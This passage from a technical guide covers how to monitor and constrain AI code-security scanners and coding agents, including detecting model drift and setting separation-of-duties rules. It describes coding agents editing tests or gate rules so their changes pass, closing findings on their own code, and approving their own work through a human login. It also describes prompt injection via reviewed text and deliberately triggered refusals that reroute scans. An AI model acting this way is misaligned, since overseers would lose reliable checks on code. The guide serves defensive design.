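Most companies can afford a full retest. The test set suggested earlier has 120 flawed changes and 300 ordinary ones. Scanning each twice at $1.68, Cloudflare's average for a full review, would cost about $1,400. A team that knows its fallback models can retest them before an outage and avoid having to hold changes during one.

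In a partial retest, a result within the scanner's normal range of variation is no reason to run the whole set.

### Keeping records and sending code to providers

A missed vulnerability can be discovered years after the merge, so the company should keep the short record for at least as long as it supports the code. These records need little storage. At two kilobytes each, the records of Cloudflare's 131,246 runs in a month would take up about 260 megabytes.

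Full session logs are larger and more sensitive than short records. They can contain source code, personal data and passwords left in files, so access to them should be at least as strict as access to the repository. It makes sense to remove passwords before calculating a log's hash and to delete full logs sooner. After the team deletes a log, the signed statement remains, but nobody can check it against the log.

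The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Kainan and Hershman report that this duty starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and that it doesn't automatically cover a tool used to develop another product. Six months may also be too short to investigate a vulnerability that escaped detection.

To keep one person from deleting the record of an embarrassing scan alone, a team can apply to its own records a rule that SLSA's *Source* sets for source code history. It permits removing content only for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends requiring an administrator and at least one other trusted person to carry out the removal, and logging that it happened.

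A hosted scanner sends source code to another company, and often sends more than the diff because an agent can open other files. The list of files read therefore also shows what left the company. Lupo and colleagues treat data about what leaves as a separate category of evidence, and note that a new rule on where data may go can change the verdict on a scanner even when its technical results stay the same.

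Before connecting a repository, the team should find out how long the provider and any intermediary keep the code, where they store it, who can read it and whether they train models on it. The team should ask the same questions about every fallback provider, since an automatic switch during an outage could otherwise send code to a company nobody has approved. If a repository is too sensitive to send anywhere, the team can run and test a model on its own servers.

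### Limiting what a misled scanner can do

A scanner reads code, comments and descriptions written by the people and agents whose work it checks, and if it uses a language model, the model may treat some of that text as instructions. A coding agent may also be able to edit the tests, pipeline files or scanner settings that determine whether its change passes. It could weaken a check without hostile intent, just to make the pipeline succeed.

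The harness should keep its own instructions separate from the material under review and mark that material as data. Cloudflare, for instance, strips any text in a merge request that could be mistaken for the harness's section markers. Cloudflare also lets teams put review instructions in a repository file. A harness that supports such files should read them from the protected main branch, because otherwise the author of a change could rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request.

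These measures lower the risk, but the model still reads instructions and data as one stream of text. A safer design assumes that the scanner will sometimes be misled and limits what it can do. Rao treats everything an AI reviewer produces as untrusted input and checks it with ordinary tools before acting on it. A team can go further by splitting the work so that no process both reads untrusted text and has the power to change anything important:

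| Who or what | Needs to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Push to its own branches and open pull requests | Approve, merge, dismiss findings or edit the gate's rules |
| AI scanner | Read the change and the files it needs | Write to the repository, see secrets or contact arbitrary websites |
| Publishing job | Check the format of findings and post them | Run code from the change or follow instructions in the findings |
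| Record service | Sign and add records | Alter or delete old records |
| Gate administrator | Propose changes to the gate's rules | Put them into effect alone |

In Cloudflare's system, replying "won't fix" closes a finding, so a coding agent with permission to comment might be able to close findings about its own code. Dismissing a security finding should require a named person to accept the risk. A scanner that approves changes needs more protection than one that only raises objections, because a change it wrongly approves may never reach a human reviewer.

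Jobs that build or test a change run its author's code, which can use whatever the job can access. Until someone trusted has reviewed the change, those jobs should have no deployment passwords, signing keys or access to other repositories. The scanner's model calls need an API key, but a gateway outside the job can add it to each request. Cloudflare appears to do something like this, since it lists headers it strips from requests and an API key it adds. It also cleans the environment variables, where jobs often keep secrets, before starting the reviewing agent.

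### Keeping the gate's rules out of the author's hands

Many teams give coding agents a file of rules or use hooks that block certain actions. Kainan and Hershman call these real controls but note that they run inside the harness, where the agent may be able to influence them. A session that never loaded the rules can still produce a commit. The final decision should therefore be made on the hosting service or another platform that the agent can't change.

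The gate should take its pipeline definition, list of required checks and list of tested configurations from a protected branch or a separate repository. If a pull request proposes new rules, the gate should judge it under the old ones. SLSA suggests two-party control for changes to the values that a verifier expects, which here would include the list of tested configurations. Without that protection, someone could add an untested model to the list and get its scans accepted.

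Tests need a less rigid rule because coding agents often have good reasons to edit them. The gate can run both the old and new tests on the agent's change and require a person's approval before the agent can remove or weaken a test. The scanner's own test set should be stored where neither coding agents nor the scanner can read it, so that its labels stay hidden.

SLSA also requires the hosting service to record which controls it enforced at the time of each change to a protected branch. If someone turns off the scan requirement for an hour, the team can no longer claim that the control has applied continuously. A new period of continuous protection begins with the first change after the requirement is restored. Investigators can use these records to make a short list of changes to scan again.

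### Separate identities for authors and approvers

SLSA's Source Level 4 requires two trusted persons, both human, to agree to each change on a protected branch. A human author counts as one of the two. If a coding agent submits a change under its own identity, two people have to review it. An AI scanner's approval doesn't count, so a team that accepts Copilot's approval as the only review of a developer's change doesn't meet Level 4.

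The specification allows permanent exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates third-party packages. But nobody should be able to influence the robot's identity or code unilaterally. A hosted AI scanner fits this definition poorly because its supplier can replace the model without asking anyone.

Separate roles help only if the accounts are separate too. In one of Kainan and Hershman's examples, an unsupervised coding agent runs under the login of a developer named Ada. In another, where Ada works alongside the agent, the record lists her as both the accountable owner and the reviewer. A gate that only checks for a reviewer's name would accept the second record. The gate should require a reviewer other than the owner, and each agent should have its own account so that it can't approve its own work through a developer's login.

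TODO Group (2026), a network of corporate open-source offices, describes OpenFab, a project that requires a set number of approvals from a list of approvers and prevents self-merging. OpenFab writes the acceptance criteria and the code, runs the checks, and then signs a record of how it made the code. Its signature therefore shows that the code passed criteria written by the same system. If that system had the wrong rule for who may see a customer's statements, the code and the criteria could share the error, and the human approvers would have to notice it.

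## Detecting when the scanner has changed or got worse

A scan record holds the model name that the provider reported, so the record can stay the same while the model behind the name changes. Ordinary service monitoring won't reveal the change either, because a weakened scanner still responds promptly and without error messages. In March 2023, developers found that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and writing code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that no production alarm went off, and that such failures usually take between a day and several weeks to notice.

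A scanner's recall can fall because the model or its hosting changed, because the harness changed, or because the team now writes different code. Each cause needs its own monitor.

| What changed | Example | Monitor | What the monitor can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or hosting | New weights or hardware behind the same name | Small, frequent probes of the provider's API | Harness changes, and whether recall rose or fell |
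| Harness | New default effort, edited system prompt | Comparison of versions and prompts, and counts of what the scanner does in each run | Whether recall rose or fell |
| Code being scanned | New framework, more changes by coding agents | Comparison of this month's changes with the test set | Anything about the scanner itself |

None of these monitors measures recall. To measure it, the team has to run the scanner on a hidden test set on a schedule. This covers the first two causes but not the third, because the test set contains older code.

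### Changes to the model or its hosting

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between a provider swapping one model for another and a model drifting while the provider considers it unchanged. Tools that identify models are suited to detecting swaps. LLMmap, for example, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But these tools average out the small variations that would reveal drift.

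Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap and very sensitive way to detect drift. Some providers will return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave its most likely tokens. These numbers carry far more information than the chosen token does. The method works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates. Providers that support this return between 5 and 20.
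2. Repeat the request, for example ten times, because the values fluctuate between identical requests.
3. Average each token's log probability. If a response leaves out a token that appears in others, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Do the same at a later time, and calculate how far the averages have moved:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

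where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages at the two times.

5. Use a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain $S$. Mix all 20 responses together, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate $S$ again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

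For example, suppose two tokens have averages of −0.40 and −1.60 on Monday and −0.50 and −1.40 on Tuesday. Then $S$ is (0.10 + 0.20)/2, or 0.15. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.15, the p-value is 0.004, and a change is a much better explanation than chance. We don't have to assume anything about how the values fluctuate, because the shuffled responses show how large $S$ gets when the date makes no difference.

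Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models, some changed by as little as one step of extra training. The last column gives each method's score for telling altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it sends | Yearly cost of hourly checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | $0.14 | 0.915 |
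| Comparing longer answers | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | $146 | 0.670 |
| Benchmark questions | 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.878 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first and third scores overlap, so the clearest advantage is the lower cost. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and commercial models may behave differently.

The researchers also checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

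For this part of the study, they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so small changes would have been missed. However, no provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

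The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return. It can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens answers. It also can't distinguish a harmless change from a damaging one. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text.

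In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that works without log probabilities. They look for prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between two tokens. At temperature zero, tiny variations in hosting make the answer to such a prompt alternate, and even a slight change to the model tends to settle it on one token. To find these prompts, they send short random prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, and each later check needs only three answers per prompt.

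Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the same prices, for a score of 0.9. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice in Together AI's public changelog that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

This method needs a temperature at or near zero, which some current Claude models don't accept. For those models, an alternative is to compare whole distributions of answers at the normal temperature. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sends 800 short requests, converts the answers to vectors and runs a permutation test on the distances between the current answers and a baseline. It adds up the evidence from successive checks and, after an alarm, uses the latest answers as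 the new baseline.

In controlled trials, the monitor flagged a new model, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the first check after the change. A shift in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect, which would be 18 hours with hourly checks or three days with a check every four hours. This gap between a change and the alarm, called the detection delay, grows quickly as changes get smaller.

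The monitor's results also depended heavily on the host. In November 2025 the same Kimi model was completely stable on its developer's own service, but nearly every check on DeepInfra triggered an alarm. With a host like that, change alarms are useless, so the team can rely only on tests of recall. In December the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

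### When only some requests reach a different model

Probes can miss a fault that affects only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's hosting in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If the fault also affects 16% of probes, a set of 24 will include about four bad responses, and the average will shift by only about a sixth of the difference between bad and normal responses.

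Providers also reroute requests because of their content, and a probe consisting of the letter "x" will never trigger this kind of rerouting. In early 2026, OpenAI's monitors rerouted traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 when it looked like risky cyber activity, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Such monitors can mistake security scanning for an attack.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes similar checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which cover everything the model reads, including files. The rules allow scanning source code for vulnerabilities, but generating an exploit or scanning compiled programs may move the conversation to Opus 4.8. A scanner that confirms its findings by writing exploits could therefore find flaws with one model and confirm them with a weaker one. Switching is on by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,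 and off by default in the API.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when an API user hasn't set up a fallback, a refusal arrives as a successful response with a stop reason of "refusal" and possibly no content. A harness that only counts findings would record zero and report a clean scan. With a fallback in place, a refusal makes the API send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One flagged file early in a scan could therefore move the rest of the scan to a model that the team never tested. Someone submitting a change might even be able to cause this deliberately by adding text that triggers a refusal.

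Each response includes the name of the model that produced it. The harness should read this name and the stop reason for every response in a scan, and treat the scan as incomplete if any response is a refusal. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that the institute's testing framework, Inspect, already records which model produced each answer. The team can then chart the daily share of refused and rerouted requests and investigate any sudden rise.

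OpenAI's current *Cybersecurity checks* states that suspicious traffic can lead to a temporary loss of access, with an explicit error code that makes the failure easier to notice. It also says that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access, so two teams using the same alias may be running different models.

### Anthropic's three harness changes

For several weeks in spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

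| In effect | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to April 20 | System prompt instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort slightly lowered quality but made waits much shorter, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and most stayed on the default even after Anthropic added notices showing how to raise the setting. The company reversed the change after five weeks.

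The second change was meant to save money and time when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. The provider's cache would have expired by then, so the harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once before resuming. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model continued working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and used tools oddly.

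This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

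The third change was a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

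Anthropic's internal tests found a loss from the first of the three problems, but Anthropic underestimated how much it mattered. For the other two, the tests left out the conditions or tasks in which the harm appeared. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* therefore slightly overstates the failure when it concludes that the tests caught none of the three. The changes also overlapped and affected different groups of users, so the complaints suggested a vague, inconsistent decline that Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

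The three changes did not affect the API or the software that runs the models, so a team monitoring only the API would have missed them all. They did affect the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents, so a security scanner built on it could have got worse too. Setting the effort explicitly would have avoided the first change, and starting a new session for each scan would have avoided the second. Pinning an earlier harness version would probably have avoided the third, since Anthropic removed the instruction through a new release.

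*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes managing updates to hosted models as controlled software dependencies. A team can do this with the harness by pinning its version and testing each new one before adopting it. Anthropic has promised to do much the same with its own harness by running broad tests for each model whenever it edits the system prompt, releasing risky changes gradually, and having more of its staff use the public version.

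If a scanner's supplier updates the harness, the team can still monitor the scanner's behaviour through measures such as files opened, tool calls, output tokens and seconds per scan, adjusted for the size of the code change. Every scan produces these numbers, so a team that runs many scans would notice a shift within hours. For example, a cut in reasoning effort should show up as shorter scans on the first day.

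A user's logs showed a change in Claude Code before Anthropic explained it. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. The agent had begun to read less before editing code. Alerts from a check for giving up early, dodging responsibility or needlessly asking permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February feature that hides the model's reasoning, but Anthropic replied that the feature affects only the display. Behavior counts like these are good evidence that something changed, but much weaker evidence of why.

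### When the code has changed

A scanner can start missing a larger share of flaws even if the scanner itself hasn't changed. Suppose it finds 90% of flaws in code that uses a popular framework and 50% in code that uses the company's own framework. If three quarters of new flaws are in the popular framework's code, overall recall is 80%. If the company moves most of its work to its own framework and the proportions reverse, recall drops to 60%. Recall on the hidden test set would still be 80%, because the test set has the old proportions.

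The team can monitor the mix of changes in place of the mix of flaws, which it can't observe directly. It can track the language, framework and size of each change, the services it touches, and whether a coding agent wrote it. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a similar monitor in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The monitor compares structured summaries of requests, so nobody has to read private text, and uses random shuffling to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. A team could compare two months of pull requests the same way.

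When the mix of code changes, the team can recalculate recall with the new proportions, as long as the test set covers every kind of code in the mix. If it doesn't, the team needs to add cases for the missing kinds. Coding agents make new kinds of code more likely, because a company that adopts one can have it writing most of its code within weeks.

Watching the scanner's alarm rate instead would take no extra work, but the rate barely changes when recall falls. In the earlier example, where 2% of changes contain a flaw, a team would need about 2,450 changes to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in recall from 80% to 20%, with a 5% risk of detecting a fall that hadn't happened. For a fall to 60%, it would need about 23,000. The alarm rate would also drop if developers started to write safer code.

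### Running a hidden test set on a schedule

The scheduled test should follow the same path as real work, and the scanner must not be able to distinguish the two. The team submits the test cases at different times of day as pull requests in a private copy of the repository, so that they pass through the production harness, prompt and routing. The test should include conditions that testers tend to skip, such as a resumed scan or a change near the size limit.

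A control chart helps the team judge the results. It plots each score against a baseline and a limit, and the team sets the limit so that an unchanged scanner rarely crosses it. Suppose each weekly run has 40 flawed cases, the baseline recall is 80%, and the alarm sounds at 26 or fewer found. If the scanner hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{26}\binom{40}{k}0.8^k\,0.2^{40-k} \approx 1.9\%.$$

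Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with other recall figures gives the chance of catching a fall.

| True recall | Chance of an alarm in one run | Average number of runs until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 1.9% | 52 |
| 77% | 5.8% | 17 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 60% | 79% | 1.3 |

A weekly test of this size therefore gives about one false alarm a year and usually catches a fall to 60% in its first run. If the change happens midway between two runs, the average delay is about five and a half days. At Cloudflare's volume, the weakened scanner would complete more than 20,000 scans in that time. The test would cost about $3,500 a year at Cloudflare's average of $1.68 for a full review. Running it daily would shorten the delay but produce about seven false alarms a year.

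Separate charts for each flaw type are worthwhile, for the same reason that the assurance claim has separate figures, but with ten charts like this one, the chance of at least one false alarm in any week is 18%. The team should widen the limits or expect to repeat some runs.

It also helps to include clean changes and chart how many the scanner wrongly flags. If recall and false alarms both fall, the scanner is reporting less, perhaps because someone told it to be brief. If recall falls while false alarms rise, the scanner has become worse at telling flawed code from sound code.

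Small falls are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of catching a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

independent cases. For a fall from 80% to 77%, that comes to about 1,100. The formula also assumes that the team knows the 80% baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from a single test, both tests need about 2,300 cases. This helps explain how Anthropic's 3% drop could get through weeks of testing. A public tracker described in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* runs 50 programming tasks a day through the ordinary Claude Code program. That is the right path to test, but far too few tasks to reveal a drop of that size in a day.

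### Adding up evidence and reusing cases

The simple chart tests each run separately, so it can miss a small drop that lasts several weeks. If the scanner finds 28, 27 and 28 of 40 flaws in three successive weeks, no single score is low enough to reach the limit. But the total is 83 of 120, and an unchanged scanner would find 83 or fewer only about 0.3% of the time.

A sequential test carries evidence over from one case to the next. To detect a fall in recall from 80% to 60%, the test starts with a score of 1. A missed flaw is twice as likely at 60% recall as at 80% (40% against 20%), so each miss doubles the score. A found flaw is three quarters as likely (60% against 80%), so each find multiplies the score by 0.75. If the score drops below 1, it returns to 1. Without this reset, months of good results would drive the score so low that a real fall would take months to show. The method is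 called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, because statisticians usually add logarithms instead of multiplying.

With an alarm at 200, this test gives a false alarm roughly every 3,000 cases and catches a fall to 60% after about 45 cases on average. The weekly chart averages one false alarm every 2,100 cases and needs 51 to catch the same fall. This gain is modest, and the greater benefit is that the team can check the score after every case, whereas anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a false alarm. The factors should match the fall that matters most. Tuned to 60%, this test needs about 160 cases to catch a fall to 70%, slightly more than the weekly chart. Any sequential test needs many cases to detect a three-point fall.

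All these figures apply when each case is a fresh draw from a large supply. Most teams will reuse the same cases, which makes a change in the scanner easier to detect. Suppose that out of 40 cases the scanner always finds 30, never finds six, and finds each of the other four half the time. It still averages 32, but its score can only range from 30 to 34, so a score of 29 proves that it has changed. With the same proportions and a well-measured baseline, a team could detect a three-point fall with about 170 cases instead of 1,100. The team should therefore set its limits from repeated runs of its own test set, because the binomial formula would make them too loose.

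The drawback is that the result applies only to those cases, so recall can fall on other kinds of flaw without affecting the score. Reused cases also become less reliable if developers tune the prompt to them or the provider trains a later model on them, because the score could then rise or hold steady while recall on new code fell.

A team can reduce these risks by rotating cases. It might keep 30 as a fixed core and replace the other ten each month from a reserve that it has never sent to the provider. New cases can be harder than the ones they replace. If the scanner finds 80% of the old ten but only 60% of the new, the expected score falls from 32 to 30, and the false-alarm rate under the binomial formula rises from 2% to 10%. Before each replacement, the team should run both sets on the current configuration and adjust the baseline.

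### Responding to an alarm

The team first repeats the test immediately, in new sessions, to confirm that something is wrong. Requiring a second score of 26 or lower would be too strict, because both runs would detect a real fall to 60% only 62% of the time. With a limit of 28 for the second run, both would detect it 73% of the time, and an unchanged scanner would fail both runs about once in 11 years of weekly tests. These figures hold only if the two runs are independent, so a team that reuses cases should again set the limits from its own data.

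If a clean scan is enough to approve a change without human review, the team should suspend those approvals before the second run. An unnecessary suspension adds only a few hours of human review. A scanner that only comments on changes can keep running while the team checks it.

Next, the team has to find the cause. It compares the records of the last good run and the failed run, looking for refusals and for any change in the model, harness version, prompt or effort setting. It also checks the results of its probes of the provider's API. If the probes detected a change on Tuesday and the test failed on Friday, that change may have caused the failure, in which case the risk began on Tuesday.

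To test a suspected cause, the team reverts one component at a time. If recall recovers with the old harness and the current model, the change to the harness caused the drop. If recall stays low, the team can send the stored prompts to the provider without the harness and compare the answers with the stored ones. The most informative cases are those that the scanner found in every earlier run and now misses.

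*AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and prompt simultaneously as the riskiest kind of change, and advises isolating the two before testing them together. Even isolated tests can give an unclear answer when changes interact. Anthropic's instruction to write less caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so reversing any one of them might have helped. The old version of a hosted model may also no longer exist.

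Once the team has confirmed the fall in performance, it restricts the scanner's role until it knows more. A scanner that approved changes can go back to blocking them, with a person reviewing each change. If false alarms have risen sharply, the scanner should only comment. If the harness is the cause, the team can usually restore its previous version the same day.

The team also has to recheck code changes that have already gone through. It can rescan them with a configuration that still passes, or have people review the riskiest. The recheck should start from the date the scanner changed, if the probes or records show one. Otherwise it should go back at least one run before the last good result, because a scanner that has fallen to 60% still has a 21% chance of passing a single run.

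The scanner returns to its old role only after results on the full test set support the original claim again. The monitor built by Leshin and colleagues adopts a new baseline after each alarm, which suits its purpose of detecting the next change. If a recall chart did the same after recall fell to 60%, then 60% would become the baseline, and the alarm would not go off again unless the scanner got even worse.

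## Learning from merged code and developers' responses

A hidden test set can contain only the kinds of flaw that the team thought to include. Production use shows which flaws the team's code authors introduce, what developers do with the scanner's findings, and which flaws turn up later in merged code. Flaws that turn up late tend to be harder to find. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past bugs of all kinds from 98 open-source projects and asked AI reviewers to check the pull requests that contained them. The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge in its top five comments, but only 64.2% of those that people had found afterward. A team that builds its test set from old review comments will therefore overestimate its scanner.

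Production evidence has its own weakness because nobody has labeled the flaws. Each signal records what somebody decided or noticed, and many things besides actual flaws can influence that.

### Comments that developers act on

The share of comments that developers act on is the easiest figure to collect. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers left on pull requests in 341 popular Python repositories. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

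Ranking the tools by these figures would be a mistake because the tools comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which were often about documentation or other ways to write the code. Convenience also affects acceptance, as developers accepted 75.5% of the comments that came with a ready-made edit and 64.6% of the rest. The highest rate, 84%, was for comments with no explanation, and nearly nine in ten of those were about surface matters such as naming and layout, so a tool could raise its score by making more trivial comments.

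A developer may accept a comment that describes no real flaw because making a harmless edit is quicker than arguing, and a coding agent told to address all feedback may accept everything. An unresolved comment may still be correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which the pull request's author had replied. In 114, the author had accepted the advice but never closed the thread. In 112, the author said the code was meant to work that way, and in 67 the author said the comment was wrong. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply, so the reason the other 93% were left unresolved is unknown.

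For security findings, it makes sense to keep separate records of whether the author changed the code and whether a person or a test confirmed the flaw. Only confirmed flaws should count toward precision.

Figures based on comments can't reveal missed flaws, even when they are called "recall". In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith measure the recall of the AI reviewer that OpenHands uses on its own code. They define it as the share of incorporated suggestions that came from the AI reviewer rather than from people. Suppose developers incorporate ten suggestions, six of them from the AI reviewer, while ten more flaws go unnoticed. Recall by this definition is 60%, although the AI reviewer found only six of 20 flaws, or 30%. Recall would also rise if the human reviewers stopped paying attention. They treat a pull request without suggestions as having perfect precision, so a reviewer that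 never commented would score 100% on precision. Their figures are still a fair measure of how much the AI reviewer contributes to reviews.

### Dismissals and overrides

A dismissal records a developer's opinion that a finding isn't worth fixing. A rise in dismissals is often an early sign of more false alarms, but developers can also be wrong or in a hurry. Their knowledge of the project seems to matter. In the threads that Cynthia and colleagues read, the most active contributors said the code was working as intended in 29% of cases, and other contributors in 17%.

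The gate should require developers to give a reason for each dismissal, because "false alarm", "we accept the risk" and "we'll fix it later" mean different things. Only false alarms count as scanner errors, and a real flaw whose fix is postponed is still in the product. An expert should also recheck a random sample of the dismissed findings. If developers dismiss 200 findings as false alarms and the expert finds four real flaws in a sample of 40, about 20 of the 200 are probably real, with a plausible range of 8 to 46.

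Overrides, or merges forced despite a block, mostly measure urgency and trust. A low rate, such as Cloudflare's 0.6% of merge requests, can mean that the findings are good or that the scanner rarely blocks anything. Dividing by blocks instead of merge requests removes that ambiguity. The team should then check how many of the overridden findings were real. If 30 of 50 were, people are giving up safety for speed, but if only two were, the scanner is blocking changes for bad reasons.

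### Merge rates of AI-reviewed changes

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), presented at the MSR 2026 conference on mining software repositories, compared AI and human reviewers by what happened to the pull requests they reviewed. Of 3,109 reviewed pull requests from coding agents, it examined the 2,456 that had received comments but no formal decision.

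| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% |

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for words that suggest an important problem, such as a crash or a vulnerability, in the comments on the 98 closed pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed. For 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words. The researchers conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to pull requests being abandoned.

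The study's design can't establish that. The study didn't measure noise in merged pull requests, which may have had just as much. A change that no person reads may already be unwanted, whatever the AI tool writes about it. The tools also included the account GitHub uses to post code scanning alerts, so rule-based scanners probably produced some of the noise. A reviewer that stopped bad changes would also lower the merge rate.

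Rejection is equally hard to interpret. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents and found a clear technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates or going stale, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. A team therefore shouldn't use "merged" and "rejected" as labels for good and bad code.

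It can even be hard to tell whether a person reviewed a change. AI tools were the only reviewers of 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that received a review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. They also found that agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less often otherwise. A team should decide who counts as an independent reviewer before charting these numbers.

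### When author and reviewer share a model

OpenAI automatically reviews every pull request in the company, and its Codex author and Codex reviewer are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors act on 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on both. But these two rates cover only problems that the reviewer noticed. If the model missed a problem both when writing the code and when reviewing it, it would make no comment, and neither rate would change.

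In its other, more relevant test, OpenAI varied how much computation the reviewer could spend on finding known issues in the company's codebase. These issues came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had verified, so the test left out whatever that reviewer had missed. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on agent-written code as computation was reduced. The agent and the reviewer may share a blind spot, or the flaws left in agent-written code may be harder for any reviewer to find because the agent has already removed the ones it could recognize. Either way, a team shouldn't give agent-written changes a cheaper review.

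*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a theoretical case that models from one family are likely to overlook the same flaws because they share much of their training. If the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it each miss 30% of the flaws, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% when they miss exactly the same ones.

Experiments suggest that having a different model review code helps only if that model is also capable. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review and rewrite the drafts without running them. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all tests.

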